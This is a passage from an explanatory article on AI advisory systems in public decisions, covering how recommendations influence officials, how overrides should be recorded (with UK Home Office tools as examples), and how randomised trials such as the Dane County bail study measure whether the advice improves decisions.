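# AI systems that advise on public decisions, and how their advice compares with officials' choices

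## What an advisory system does and who decides

Public bodies decide how long a traffic light stays green, which restaurant an inspector visits, who receives sickness benefit, and what a house is worth for tax purposes. In some of these areas, they now use advisory systems. An advisory system is software that proposes a decision, which a person or committee with legal authority may accept, change or reject. A recommendation is the specific action it proposes in one case. Advisory systems range from Google's Green Light, which suggests signal timings to city traffic engineers, to an AI adviser that the United Arab Emirates has announced for its cabinet.

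Comparing an AI system's advice with officials' choices to see which is better means little until we know what the system's developers built it to achieve and how free the officials were to ignore it.

Many of the decisions at issue are administrative decisions in the legal sense. *Automated decision-making and good administration* (Roehl, 2023), a study based on interviews with 43 insiders of Danish public administration, defines an administrative decision as a legally binding decision on what is lawful in a specific case, for a specific person or firm. Examples include granting childcare benefit and refusing permission to build a house. Most democracies attach duties to such decisions, including duties to give reasons and to treat similar cases alike, and these still apply when a public body uses software. Retiming the traffic lights at a junction falls outside the definition because it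 isn't directed at a specific person or firm. An official still makes the final decision there, but fewer legal requirements apply to how she makes it.

### From information to full automation

The usual way to describe how people and machines divide work comes from engineering. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four jobs that a machine can take over (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and asked how far to automate each. The best-known scale in that literature has ten levels, but four positions are enough for public decisions.

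Advisory systems differ in how much they leave to the official. The least automated supply information. They collect the file, display the traffic counts or flag a missing document, and the official works out what to do. Others make a recommendation that the official must accept before anything happens. More automated systems act unless the official objects. For example, a new signal plan goes live at midnight on Sunday if nobody has stopped it. With full automation, the decision takes effect before any official has looked at the case.

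Advisory systems occupy the two middle positions, between systems that present data without proposing anything and fully automated systems, which have nobody to advise. The two middle positions differ in what happens if the official does nothing. In one, a plan takes effect only if the engineer accepts it. In the other, it takes effect unless she objects, so it can start while she is on holiday. Roehl's own scale for public administration goes from presented data through suggested decisions to fully automated ones, with no step for systems that act unless someone objects. That arrangement seems to be rare in casework.

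The same system can decide some cases itself and advise staff on others. Roehl and Crompvoets (2025), in *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, studied four areas of Danish administration. In three of them, illness benefits, agricultural subsidies and property valuation, the systems fully automate 70 to 80% of decisions, although two of the three systems were still being introduced at the time of the study. When a case is complex or lacks essential data, the system suggests a procedural step to a member of staff, who carries it out and hands the case back. Property valuation alone involves about 1.7 million decisions a year, so staff would still be involved in 340,000 if only a fifth were not fully automated.

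The remaining area was work retention, which concerns people returning to employment after long illness. Staff handle every case, making about 120,000 decisions a year, and the system suggests which steps to take. A suggested step is weaker than a suggested outcome, but it affects which facts the caseworker has when she decides, so it can still influence the result.

### Fixed authority, moving influence

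Roehl and Crompvoets describe arrangements like these as shared decision authority, but it is more useful here to distinguish legal authority from practical influence. Legal authority belongs to whoever must approve a decision to make it binding. Practical influence is how often the decision would have been different if the recommendation had been different. A statute can settle who has legal authority, but not how much practical influence a recommendation has.

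McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, give a precise way to describe how a recommendation influences an official's decision. D(r) is the decision the official would make in a given case after receiving recommendation r. Suppose r is either "inspect" or "don't inspect". If D is the same under both, the recommendation had no influence on that case. If D matches r both times, the recommendation determined the decision. The official has the same formal authority either way. McLaughlin and Spiess then assume that a recommendation never pushes people away from what it recommends. Under that assumption, two facts describe the official's response to a case: what she would do without a recommendation, and whether she complies when she gets one.

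In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the official's decision, D, depends on the whole pattern of advice as well as on the current recommendation. An inspector will probably go if a system picks out three restaurants a month, but she will soon stop paying attention if it recommends inspecting every restaurant in town.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reports that an algorithm's advice influenced people much more when they saw it only some of the time. The study asked 1,096 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to estimate how likely each of 50 criminal defendants was to break the terms of release before trial. When participants made a first estimate, then always saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise their own, the advice scored 0.32 on Noti and Chen's measure of how strongly it moved the final answer. When the algorithm's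 estimate appeared only for some defendants, picked at random, the score was 0.77. When a trained model chose when to show the estimate, which it did for 37% of predictions, the score was 0.81.

The random arrangement is the most informative because nobody had selected the cases in which advice would help most, so better-aimed advice cannot explain the effect. The algorithm was the same throughout, and participants could always ignore it. Only how often they saw its advice changed. The participants were online workers, not judges, and their answers did not affect any defendant's liberty, so the size of the effect in a courthouse is unknown. But the experiment shows that the advice's influence can more than double without any change in the human's right to decide.

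Workload can have the same effect without any psychological cause. A hypothetical caseworker has 60 cases to decide in a 450-minute working day, and the legal right to reject the system's recommendation in every one. Accepting a recommendation takes her 5 minutes, but rejecting one takes 25 because she must write out reasons and find a supervisor to countersign. The day's work takes 440 minutes if she rejects seven recommendations and 460 if she rejects eight, so she has time to reject at most seven.

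Officials might accept most of a system's advice because the advice is good, because rejecting it is difficult, or because they have stopped checking it, a habit known as automation bias. Knowing that a human made the final decision isn't enough to tell which.

### Four ways of producing a recommendation

Whoever designs the advice gains some influence over the decision, so it matters how the advice is produced. Most advisory systems use one of four methods, which differ in their inputs, their outputs and, most importantly, where in the process someone chooses the objective.

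#### A risk score with a cut-off

A developer fits a statistical model to past cases with known outcomes. Noti and Chen used a model that drew on data from 47,141 American defendants. Courts had released all of them before trial, and about 30% went on to break their release terms. The model takes a description of a new defendant that leaves out race and gender, and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that this defendant will break the release terms.

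That number recommends nothing. A judge who reads "0.15" still has to decide whether 0.15 is a lot. To turn a score into a recommendation someone must add a cut-off, and a cut-off is a claim about costs. McLaughlin and Spiess write the costs down for the case of hiring: one for turning away a good worker, another for taking on a bad one. The same reasoning works for restaurant inspections. Let p be the probability of a serious violation, M the cost of missing one, and W the cost of a wasted visit. Staying away has an expected cost of p × M. Visiting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W. Visiting is the cheaper option whenever

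p > W / (W + M).

The cut-off for a visit is 0.10 if a missed violation is nine times as bad as a wasted visit, and 0.20 if it is four times as bad. The same restaurant, with a score of 0.15, would get a visit under the first valuation but not under the second.

The developer typically chooses what to predict, and the agency should decide how serious each kind of error is, though it often does so only implicitly. An agency that adopts a cutoff of 0.5 because it looks neutral is treating a missed violation as no worse than a wasted trip, perhaps without noticing. If it instead visits the thirty highest-scoring sites because it can manage only thirty visits, the trade-off between these errors depends on its staffing budget.

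#### An optimiser with an objective and constraints

An optimiser deals with many linked choices together, whereas a risk score deals with one case at a time. The optimiser's designer specifies the quantities that the public body controls, an objective that gives every possible plan a number, and constraints that no plan may break. The software also uses data on costs, risks or demand. It searches for the permitted plan with the best number and recommends it.

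Suppose a city has 20 inspections a week to divide between two districts. A visit finds a serious violation 30% of the time in the north and 10% of the time in the south, however many visits each district gets. If the objective is to find as many serious violations as possible, the best plan sends all 20 visits north and finds 6 a week on average. If a constraint requires at least 5 visits to the south, the best plan sends 15 north and 5 south and finds 5 a week on average, 4.5 in the north and 0.5 in the south.

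The constraint therefore leaves one more violation undiscovered each week. That may well be justified, since southern diners are entitled to some protection, and restaurants that never expect a visit may get worse. The optimiser can calculate how many violations the constraint leaves undiscovered, but not whether protecting those diners justifies it. A council could reasonably set the constraint and leave the arithmetic to the software. The danger is that nobody specifies something that matters. If the objective and constraints both omit the burden of inspections on small businesses, the optimiser gives it a weight of zero, and whoever wrote the code has made that choice by default.

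#### A simulation searched for the best policy

Sometimes nobody can write a reliable formula for the effect of a plan, because people react to it. Drivers may find another route, and taxpayers may work less or declare less income. A designer can then build a simulated population, with rules for how each member responds. The software tries a policy in the simulation, scores the result, adjusts the policy and tries again, perhaps many thousands of times. One technique for guiding this search is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The output is a policy, such as a schedule of tax rates or a rule for changing traffic signals as queues grow, together with its score in the simulation.

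The designer chooses the score here too, but the behavioural assumptions can matter just as much. In a simple tax model with one flat rate t, the income people declare is proportional to (1 − t)^e, where e measures how strongly they respond to tax. Revenue is then proportional to t(1 − t)^e, which is highest when t = 1/(1 + e). A search for the rate that raises the most revenue will therefore settle on 80% if the designer assumes e is 0.25, and on 50% if the designer assumes e is 1.

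Another risk of a long search is that some of the many policies it tries will score well only because of errors in the simulation. The search cannot distinguish these from good policies, so its recommendation is only as trustworthy as the simulated population.

#### A language model that drafts options and reasons

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to continue a passage plausibly, and usually trained further to give answers that people rate highly. Its input is an instruction, the case file, the relevant regulations and perhaps earlier decisions. Its output is prose, which might be a memo that sets out several options, recommends one and gives reasons.

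Officials will find this form of advice the most familiar, but it is the hardest to define. The other three methods have an objective that people could, in principle, write down and debate, while this one may not. The developer's training shaped what the model tends to favour, and the public body's standing instructions and the official's wording of the question each narrowed it further. "Which plan cuts delay the most?" and "Which plan is fairest to bus users?" can produce different memos from the same file, and so may the same question asked twice.

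The written reasons are part of the text the model generated, and they don't necessarily describe the process that led to the preferred option. An official can still check them like any other argument, by asking whether the facts are right and whether the conclusion follows. But she can't treat a persuasive paragraph as evidence that someone weighed the options.

A public body can combine methods. For example, a language model could write the covering memo for a plan that an optimiser produced. The advice would then reflect the optimiser's objective, whether or not the memo mentioned it.

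### Disagreements of fact and of value

All four methods depend on someone's view of what counts as a good result. An official who rejects a recommendation may disagree with the calculation or with that view. The difference is easiest to see in a hypothetical example of a junction.

An advisory system recommends a new signal plan that would save 100 car passengers 6 seconds each and delay 40 bus passengers by 12 seconds each. The system counts every passenger equally, so the plan saves 600 person-seconds and loses 480, a net saving of 120. The engineer in charge works for a city that wants people to take the bus, and she counts bus passengers double. That raises the loss to 960 and leaves a net loss of 360, so she rejects the plan.

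She accepts every number in the system's forecast, so she has not made a mistake about the junction. Her disagreement with the system's advice is about how much a bus passenger's time should count, and it would remain even if both sides knew the plan's effects to the second. The break-even weight is 600/480, or 1.25. Anyone who counts a bus passenger as more than 1.25 car passengers should reject the plan, and anyone who counts a bus passenger as less should accept it.

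In a second version of the case, the engineer counts everyone equally, but she knows that a school lets out nearby and believes the buses carry 60 people at that hour. By her estimate, bus passengers lose 720 person-seconds and the plan has a net loss of 120. She rejects it again, and an outside observer couldn't tell the two rejections apart. This time, though, the disagreement is about a fact, and someone could settle it within days by counting passengers at the bus stop.

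Real disputes usually mix questions of fact with questions of value. When the engineer says that bus passengers should count double, she may mean that the city has decided to favour them. Or she may mean that a 12-second delay at this junction makes people miss a connecting train, so the true delay is far longer. The second claim is factual, even though she has expressed it as a weight. A useful test is to ask what would change her mind. If a count or measurement would, at least part of the disagreement is about facts.

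In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the human decision-maker may have private information that the algorithm lacks, and may also have different preferences from the organisation that designed it. Their running example is a company whose managers hire staff. They assume that the company's preferences set the standard, so a manager who hires a friend over a better candidate has made the wrong decision.

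That assumption does not apply well to public bodies. A software supplier or an analyst two departments away may have set the weights, while the official who rejects the recommendation may be the person to whom the legislature gave the choice. It is then far from obvious whose preferences are the deviant ones. An evaluation that scores everyone in unweighted person-seconds will record the engineer's first rejection as a loss of 120, but that figure measures how far her values differ from the designer's.

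### Statistical against expert prediction

There is a long record of comparing experts with formulas on questions of fact. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed such studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that there were about 20 at the time, and that the formula did as well as the experts or better in every one. The oldest, from 1928, concerned a public decision, parole in Illinois. A bare count of favourable factors predicted failure on parole much better than three prison psychiatrists did, though the psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting success. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found formulas about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially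 better in 33 to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. Of the 136 studies in an earlier tally from the same project, reported by Grove and Meehl, 64 favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the expert. The experts did worse overall even though they always had at least as much information as the formula, and often more. But these studies compared predictions about health and human behaviour, such as diagnoses, parole violations and success in a job. They did not cover signal plans or tax schedules, or address whose objective was the right one.

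Grove and Meehl also did not ask whether experts do better after seeing the formula's answer, as an advisory system is supposed to help them do. They had little patience with professionals who said that they used both methods, arguing that when the two disagree about a case, one has to go with one or the other. That is true, but public bodies have adopted the combination anyway, with an official choosing case by case which to follow, and its record is mixed. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review by Hemmer and colleagues that found 53 articles reporting results for people alone, for the algorithm alone and for people with the algorithm's help. People with help did best in 16, but in most of the articles either the person or the algorithm alone would have done at least as well. In McLaughlin and Spiess's own online hiring experiment, people with help did better than either unaided people or any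 algorithm alone when the recommendations were designed to sway only the cases in which people were unsure.

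## Recording where officials and the machine disagree

The engineer in the junction example rejected the same plan twice, once over values and once over a fact, and a good record would have shown the reason for each rejection. The record has to be made at the time of the decision, because officials forget their reasons, suppliers update their models, and databases overwrite the facts that a recommendation relied on.

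A record of disagreement needs to distinguish divergences from overrides, which people often lump together. A divergence is any difference between the machine's recommendation and the official's decision, whether or not the official saw the recommendation. An override is a decision against the recommendation by an official who has seen it. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the decision matches the recommendation.

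### What one record contains

Here is an invented entry from a city housing department. When a tenant reports damp, an official decides how soon a surveyor should visit, and an advisory system recommends a deadline.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version | 3.2, with a cut-off of 0.40 for an urgent visit |
| Inputs and their date | Repair history, building age and tenancy file, copied on 2 March; tenancy file last updated in November |
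| Recommendation | Routine visit within 28 days (score 0.31) |
| Official's own choice before seeing it | Visit within 5 days (3 March, 10:05) |
| Final decision | Visit within 5 days (3 March, 10:12) |
| Reason for override | A baby with a breathing illness lives in the flat |
| Facts the system lacked | The baby was born in January; the tenant mentioned him on the phone |
| Outcome and its date | Surveyor found extensive mould in the bedroom (7 March) |

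The version field includes the cut-off because the same score would have produced an urgent recommendation at a cut-off of 0.30, leaving nothing to override. A yearly total can also hide differences between versions. If staff accepted 300 of 500 recommendations from version 3.1 and 450 of 500 from version 3.2, the agreement rate for the year is 75%, although it was 60% for version 3.1 and 90% for version 3.2.

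The date of the inputs helps locate the fault. The tenancy file was four months old and predated the baby's birth, so the department needs fresher data, and retraining the model on the same files would not help.

The override reason and the missing facts overlap in this entry, but they need separate fields because some disagreements are about values. An official who believes that families with children should always come first would give that as her reason and leave the missing facts blank. From fifty entries like hers, the department could conclude that its staff and its software are pursuing different objectives. If the fifty entries instead listed unrecorded births, it would know to fix a data feed.

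The outcome is the easiest field to misread. A surveyor who came on day 28 would probably have found the mould too, so finding it earlier does not by itself show that the official was right. That depends on whether the extra three weeks would have harmed the child. The department will also learn less about homes it chose not to visit. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

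Staff need somewhere to report missing or wrong facts. One UK border system didn't give them a dedicated channel, although it is a watchlist and not an advisory system. The Information Commissioner's Office explains in *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, switched to a new system called Helios on 2 October 2024. Before then, a dedicated team corrected errors in real time. Under Helios, border staff had to report errors to whoever owned the original data, without a dedicated channel for doing so. The Home Office also told them to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to tell whose record was wrong.

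In the first ten days staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer correct the records. The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system on 25 October 2025, more than a year after the switch. By March 2026 staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. Some of those reports may have been a backlog. Even so, the errors reported in October 2024 would have made the watchlist look far more accurate than it was, and some people on it were wrongly held for extra checks.

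### Advice first, official first, or advice hidden

The same fields in a record mean different things depending on when the official sees the machine's recommendation. An ordinary record shows what she decided after seeing it, but measuring the advice's influence also requires knowing what she would have decided without it.

Suppose that the housing department handles 100 damp reports and that its officials, working unaided, would match the system's recommendation in 70 of them.

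**When the advice is shown first**, the official reads the recommendation and then decides. She and the system now agree in 88 cases, and the department has a record of 12 overrides. This order takes almost no extra effort because most people would use the software this way anyway. But the department can't tell how many of the 88 decisions she would have reached by herself. A supplier could quote the 88% as proof that the system matches expert judgement, even though the advice produced 18 percentage points of that agreement.

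The official can enter a choice before seeing the recommendation, then make a final decision after seeing it. In 100 cases, for example, her first choice might match the recommendation in 70, and she might switch to the recommendation in 12 of the other 30. The department can then check whether switching improved each of those 12 decisions. No other order of these steps allows that check case by case.

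Asking officials for a first choice takes up their time. If each one takes 4 minutes, the caseworker with 60 cases would spend 240 minutes of a 450-minute day on them. Asking in a random tenth of cases would cut that to 24 minutes. The software has to pick the cases, because an official who picked them herself could avoid the ones she found hard.

Recording a choice before seeing the system's advice can also change the final decision. An official who has put her answer in writing may defend it, so her final decisions may agree with the system less often than if she had seen the advice at the start. Or she may treat the first choice as a formality and enter "routine" every time, knowing that she can change it a minute later. Timestamps help to detect this, because a first choice made three seconds after the file opened is weak evidence of what she thinks.

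In **shadow running**, the department stores the system's recommendations without showing them to officials or acting on them. A test of speed-limit software on Interstate 24 in Tennessee used this arrangement. The housing department would learn that officials and the system agree in 70 cases, without taking any extra time from officials, but it would learn nothing about how officials use advice. All 30 disagreements would be divergences, not overrides, because the officials saw no recommendations to reject.

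During the test, the department pays for software that has no influence on decisions. It may also store a warning that nobody reads. For example, the hidden recommendation might be "urgent" when the official chooses "routine", and a child then falls ill. The department should decide in advance whether anyone monitors the hidden recommendations and when that person may intervene. Each case in which the monitor intervenes has to be excluded from the comparison, and these will tend to be the most serious cases.

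Shadow running is best suited to the months before launch, because it's the only one of the three that records officials' judgement before the system can influence it. An official who has read 5,000 recommendations can often guess the next one, so even her honest first choice may partly repeat what she has learned from them.

### When only a rejection needs a reason

A rule about recording can affect the decision as well as the record. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) may be an example. The Home Office described it to the data protection and freedom of information regulator (Information Commissioner's Office, *Decision notice*, 2024). IPIC uses fixed business rules, not a trained model. These rules select records that meet certain conditions and recommend which immigration action staff could consider next. Managers can narrow the pool to suit their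 priorities, and the tool returns the results in order of priority. A member of staff then accepts the recommended action as appropriate or rejects it.

The campaign group Privacy International objects to how those two options work. According to its reading of documents the Home Office disclosed, officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and they can change a rejected recommendation for longer than an accepted one. The group argues that staff with targets and backlogs will approve recommendations because that is less work.

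The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, that it encourages staff to reject one when the action isn't appropriate, and that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect an irregular migrant. The regulator accepted this description after reviewing the withheld material in full, but it was ruling on whether the Home Office could keep parts of its documents secret, not on how carefully staff check recommendations. The Home Office's replies don't cover the explanation rule, so the evidence for that rule is Privacy International's account of the documents.

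The two accounts are compatible. An office can have no target for acceptances, sincerely encourage rejections, and still make rejecting more expensive.

A small model shows how much that could matter. Let q be the probability, in the official's own view, that the recommendation is wrong. Let L be the number of minutes she would spend to avoid a mistake, and assume that a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection are equally bad. An explanation takes c minutes. Accepting has an expected cost of q × L, and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − q) × L + c. She will reject only if

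q > 1/2 + c / (2L).

If no explanation is needed, c is zero and she rejects a recommendation whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If an explanation takes 10 minutes (c = 10) and she would spend 50 minutes to avoid a mistake (L = 50), the threshold rises to 60%, so she accepts a recommendation that she thinks is 55% likely to be wrong. A backlog raises the threshold further because it leaves her less time for each case, which lowers L. The threshold is 75% at L = 20 and 100% at L = 10, where she never rejects a recommendation.

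Requiring reasons only when officials reject a recommendation has some merit. The department needs those reasons to correct the system, and it may not need an explanation for each acceptance. The extra work may also discourage officials from rejecting good advice on a hunch, which is a real concern given how often formulas matched or beat experts in the studies that Grove and Meehl collected. But a department that wants this deterrent can't cite a high acceptance rate as evidence that its staff find the recommendations sound, since some officials will have accepted them to avoid the extra work. It will also collect hundreds of reasons for thinking the system wrong and none for thinking it right, so a supervisor can review officials' reasoning only for rejections.

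Requiring an explanation whether officials accept or override the advice would remove the tilt, because c would appear on both sides and cancel out. It would also take 300 minutes a day, at 5 minutes for each of 60 cases, and officials in a hurry would start pasting in stock phrases. A less time-consuming rule is to ask for an explanation in a random tenth of cases, after the official has decided and regardless of her choice. The expected effort of explaining is then the same for both choices, and the daily total falls to 30 minutes. But the department loses nine in ten of its written reasons for overrides. A short menu of reasons for every decision, including acceptances, would recover some of that information.

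It's less clear that the different time limits favour acceptance. Suppose that officials accept 70 recommendations out of 100, and later want to reverse a tenth of their acceptances and a tenth of their rejections. If they can reverse both, they end up with 66 acceptances. If acceptances are final immediately and only rejections can be reversed, they end up with 73. This example supports Privacy International. But an unsure official might prefer the option she can undo, and so reject more often at the start. Finding out which effect is larger would take a record of every change and when it was made.

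IPIC also shows why records should separate the final decision from the response to the recommendation. The Home Office told the regulator that accepting a recommendation doesn't carry out the action, because staff must still enter it in the main caseworking system. An agreement rate calculated from IPIC's accept button would include actions that never happened. The Home Office checks data and business rules once a year on a random sample. This check can reveal a rule that selects the wrong records, but finding out whether caseworkers accept recommendations they should have rejected would also require reviewing their decisions.

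People disagree even about what IPIC recommends. The Home Office says the tool only suggests which case to prioritise and isn't used for decisions on visas, leave to remain, removal directions or bail. The person who had requested the documents argued that they pointed to a wider use, but the regulator disagreed. Yet the Home Office defines accepting a recommendation as judging that an immigration action is appropriate, which is more than agreeing to open a file.

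The dispute has since moved from the tool's secrecy to its legality. On 18 August 2025 Privacy International filed a complaint with the regulator, which it summarises in *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*. The complaint, which Computer Weekly reports is 94 pages long, also covers a tool for reviewing the electronic monitoring of migrants. Among other breaches of data protection law, the group alleges that "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. It also argues that human review may be so limited in some cases that the decision is in effect solely automated, which the law restricts. Privacy International's page on the case lists no ruling. A more recent report by Open Rights Group, another campaign organisation, again named IPIC among the Home Office's tools. According to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being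 secretly used by the UK Home Office*, the Home Office replied that AI doesn't replace human decisions and said it plans to publish updated results on how its tools perform.

### What governments must log and publish

A public body could record every field in the housing entry without publishing any of them. Most rules on this subject concern either a log of what the software did or a public description of it, and neither is a record of where officials disagreed with its advice.

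The record-keeping rules in the European Union's AI Act are mainly about logs. Article 12 covers high-risk systems, which include many used in benefits, policing and migration. Once the duty applies, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how they operated. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, the log must also identify the people who verified the result. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 14 deals separately with human oversight.

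Neither Article 12 nor Article 26 requires anyone to publish an override rate, and an automatic log may not contain what is needed to calculate one. If staff enter the final decision in a different system, as they do with IPIC, the software's log ends at the recommendation or at a click on "accept". The log won't contain the official's unaided choice unless somebody adds a step to record it. If an appeal takes a year and the body deletes its logs after the six-month minimum, the recommendation will also be gone before anyone knows whether the decision was upheld.

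The UK's main instrument is a publication duty, set out in the government's *Algorithmic transparency recording standard guidance for public sector bodies*. Central departments must publish records of their algorithmic tools in an online repository, and the government encourages other public bodies to do the same. The duty covers tools, live or in a public pilot, that deal directly with citizens or significantly influence decisions about people, with exemptions on grounds such as national security. According to a UK government press release, the records describe how the tool uses data, what technology it relies on, how the department manages risks, and how trained staff still make the final decision. The press release doesn't list override rates or later outcomes among the contents.

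Unlike the housing entry, which describes a particular decision, a transparency record of this kind describes how a department's decisions are made. A department can truthfully publish that trained staff decide every case, whether they reject one recommendation in three or one in three thousand.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closer to covering results. It requires federal departments to publish an impact assessment of a system and information on how effectively the system meets its programme's objectives. Override rates and later outcomes would fit in such a report. But "effectiveness" is a broad word, and a department could probably satisfy the requirement with figures on processing times.

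Where publication isn't compulsory, outsiders have to request the information, and IPIC shows how slow that can be. The request behind the regulator's ruling, dated 18 October 2023, included questions about what information caseworkers see with a recommendation and how the Home Office trains them. The Home Office at first refused to answer either. It released redacted user guides on 1 October 2024, after the Information Commissioner's Office had issued a formal notice to obtain its response. The regulator then allowed it to withhold the rest because disclosure could help people evade immigration controls. That argument concerns the criteria for selecting cases, and is a much weaker reason to withhold the number of recommendations that staff accepted and rejected, which would not help a migrant avoid selection.

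## Working out who was right

If the Home Office published how many IPIC recommendations its staff accept and reject, readers would learn how often officials and the software disagree, but not which is usually right. To judge that, they would need to know what happened after the decisions, and often what would have happened if the other choice had been made.

### What detention hides

Researchers have studied the selective labels problem most closely in bail decisions, which are a clear example of it. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go free until trial. If she releases someone who then commits a crime or misses a court date, the mistake usually becomes known within months. But a mistaken detention never does, because nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released.

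A simple count of known failures therefore favours harshness. A judge who detained everyone would have a perfect record.

Evaluators can be misled if they assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same age, charge and criminal history. Judges also react to things that are missing from the data, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions. Suppose two 24-year-olds have identical files, but one threatens a witness in the courtroom. The judge detains him and releases the other, who then causes no trouble. An evaluator working from the files would conclude that the judge had detained a harmless man.

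### Why showing advice at random helps

To test an AI's advice, a court can show the judge the AI's recommendation in a random half of cases and leave every decision to her. The court can't release defendants at random to see what they do, and nobody can count all the errors in either half. Even so, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) prove in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that this design is enough to measure whether the advice reduces errors.

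The argument starts with a fact about defendants that doesn't depend on the judge. Some would behave well if released and the rest would not. Because chance alone decides which cases come with advice, the share who would behave well is the same in both halves, apart from random variation. The judge either releases such a person, which is correct, or detains him, which is wrongful. So in each half

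share who would behave well = correct releases + wrongful detentions.

The left side is the same with and without advice. If correct releases fall by some amount, wrongful detentions must therefore rise by exactly that amount:

change in wrongful detentions = −(change in correct releases).

Court records show which releases were right, because the person stayed out of trouble, and which were missed risks, because the person reoffended. An evaluator can therefore work out how the advice changed both kinds of error.

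Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases in each half.

| | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 650 | −50 |
| Released and reoffended (missed risks) | 140 | 110 | −30 |
| Released and behaved well (correct releases) | 560 | 540 | −20 |
| Detained | 300 | 350 | +50 |
| Detained but would have behaved well (wrongful detentions) | unknown | unknown | +20 |

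With the advice, missed risks fall by 30 and wrongful detentions rise by 20, so total errors fall by 10, whatever the original total was. Without advice, the judge missed 140 risks and may have wrongly detained anywhere from none to all of her 300 detainees, so her total could be anywhere between 140 and 440 errors.

The advice led the judge to detain 50 more defendants on balance, 30 more who would have reoffended and 20 more who would not. If she had instead detained 50 of her 700 released defendants at random, she would have stopped only about 10 reoffenders. So the advice directed her towards riskier people.

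Whether that made her decisions better depends on how bad each error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues give a missed risk a weight of 1 and let the user choose the weight, w, of a wrongful detention. The advice then changes the weighted total of errors by −30 + 20w. The total falls by 10 at w = 1, stays the same at w = 1.5, and rises by 10 at w = 2, in which case the court should switch the advice off. Two people can therefore accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the advice helped, because they weigh wrongful detentions differently.

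The proof also assumes that the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision. If she told a man that the computer had rated him dangerous, he might behave differently, and the two halves would no longer be comparable. The proof further assumes that advice in one case doesn't affect her decisions in others. A judge who learns from the tool's recommendations on Monday may apply what she learned on Tuesday, when she sees no recommendation. That would shrink the difference between the halves and make useful advice appear not to help.

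### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment is a points formula based on age and criminal history. It scores a defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of committing a new crime, and gives a yes or no for the risk of a violent crime. Fixed rules combine these scores with other information, such as the county's resources, to recommend one of two decisions.

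The judge chooses between the same two options, a signature bond and cash bail. With a signature bond, the defendant can go free without paying anything, while cash bail requires him to deposit money first. Some defendants given cash bail pay and go home, and some given signature bonds stay in jail because immigration or other authorities want them held, so cash bail isn't the same as detention. The wrongful detentions in the general argument therefore correspond here to unnecessary cash bail, meaning cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond.

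The published analysis covers 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. The researchers used only first arrests, to limit the influence of one case on another, and they present the results as an illustration of the method until they complete the final analysis. An earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts behind the agreement rates.

| Recommendation and decision | Without advice (943 cases) | With advice (948 cases) |
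|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Both cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Tool cash bail, judge signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Tool signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Agreement rate | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The advice clearly had some influence. Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Yet the judge imposed cash bail about as often with the advice (25.6% of cases) as without it (25.2%). Most likely, the advice led the judge to move some defendants from cash bail to a signature bond and about as many the other way.

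These changes didn't make the decisions measurably more accurate. When Ben-Michael and colleagues looked at new crimes, they found no statistically significant change in missed risks, unnecessary cash bail or total errors. The same was true for men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants separately. They also didn't find that seeing the recommendation made the judge better at choosing when to depart from it.

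The null result doesn't rule out a small benefit, because with fewer than 1,000 cases per arm the trial could easily have missed a change of one or two errors per hundred cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues also searched for a rule that would show the advice only where it helped. The best rule they found shows it only for defendants who have fairly high scores for both missing court and new crime and are also flagged for violence. They estimate that this rule would reduce the error rate by about one percentage point.

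### Comparing the judge with the tool alone

In Dane County the tool never made the decision itself, so the trial did not directly measure how well it would have done alone. But the researchers could calculate its recommendation in every case, which is enough to work out a range for its performance.

Suppose the judge and the tool differ in 300 of the 1,000 invented cases that she decided without advice. The cases where they agree don't affect the comparison, because both are right or both are wrong. In 200 of those 300, the tool recommends detention and the judge releases the defendant, so there is a record of whether these defendants reoffended. If 50 did, following the tool would have prevented 50 missed risks and caused 150 wrongful detentions.

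In the remaining 100 cases, the tool recommends release and she detains, so nobody knows what the defendants would have done if released. Following the tool would have avoided 100 wrongful detentions if they would all have behaved well, and added 100 missed risks if they would all have reoffended. Combining these extremes with the results from the other group gives a range for each kind of error.

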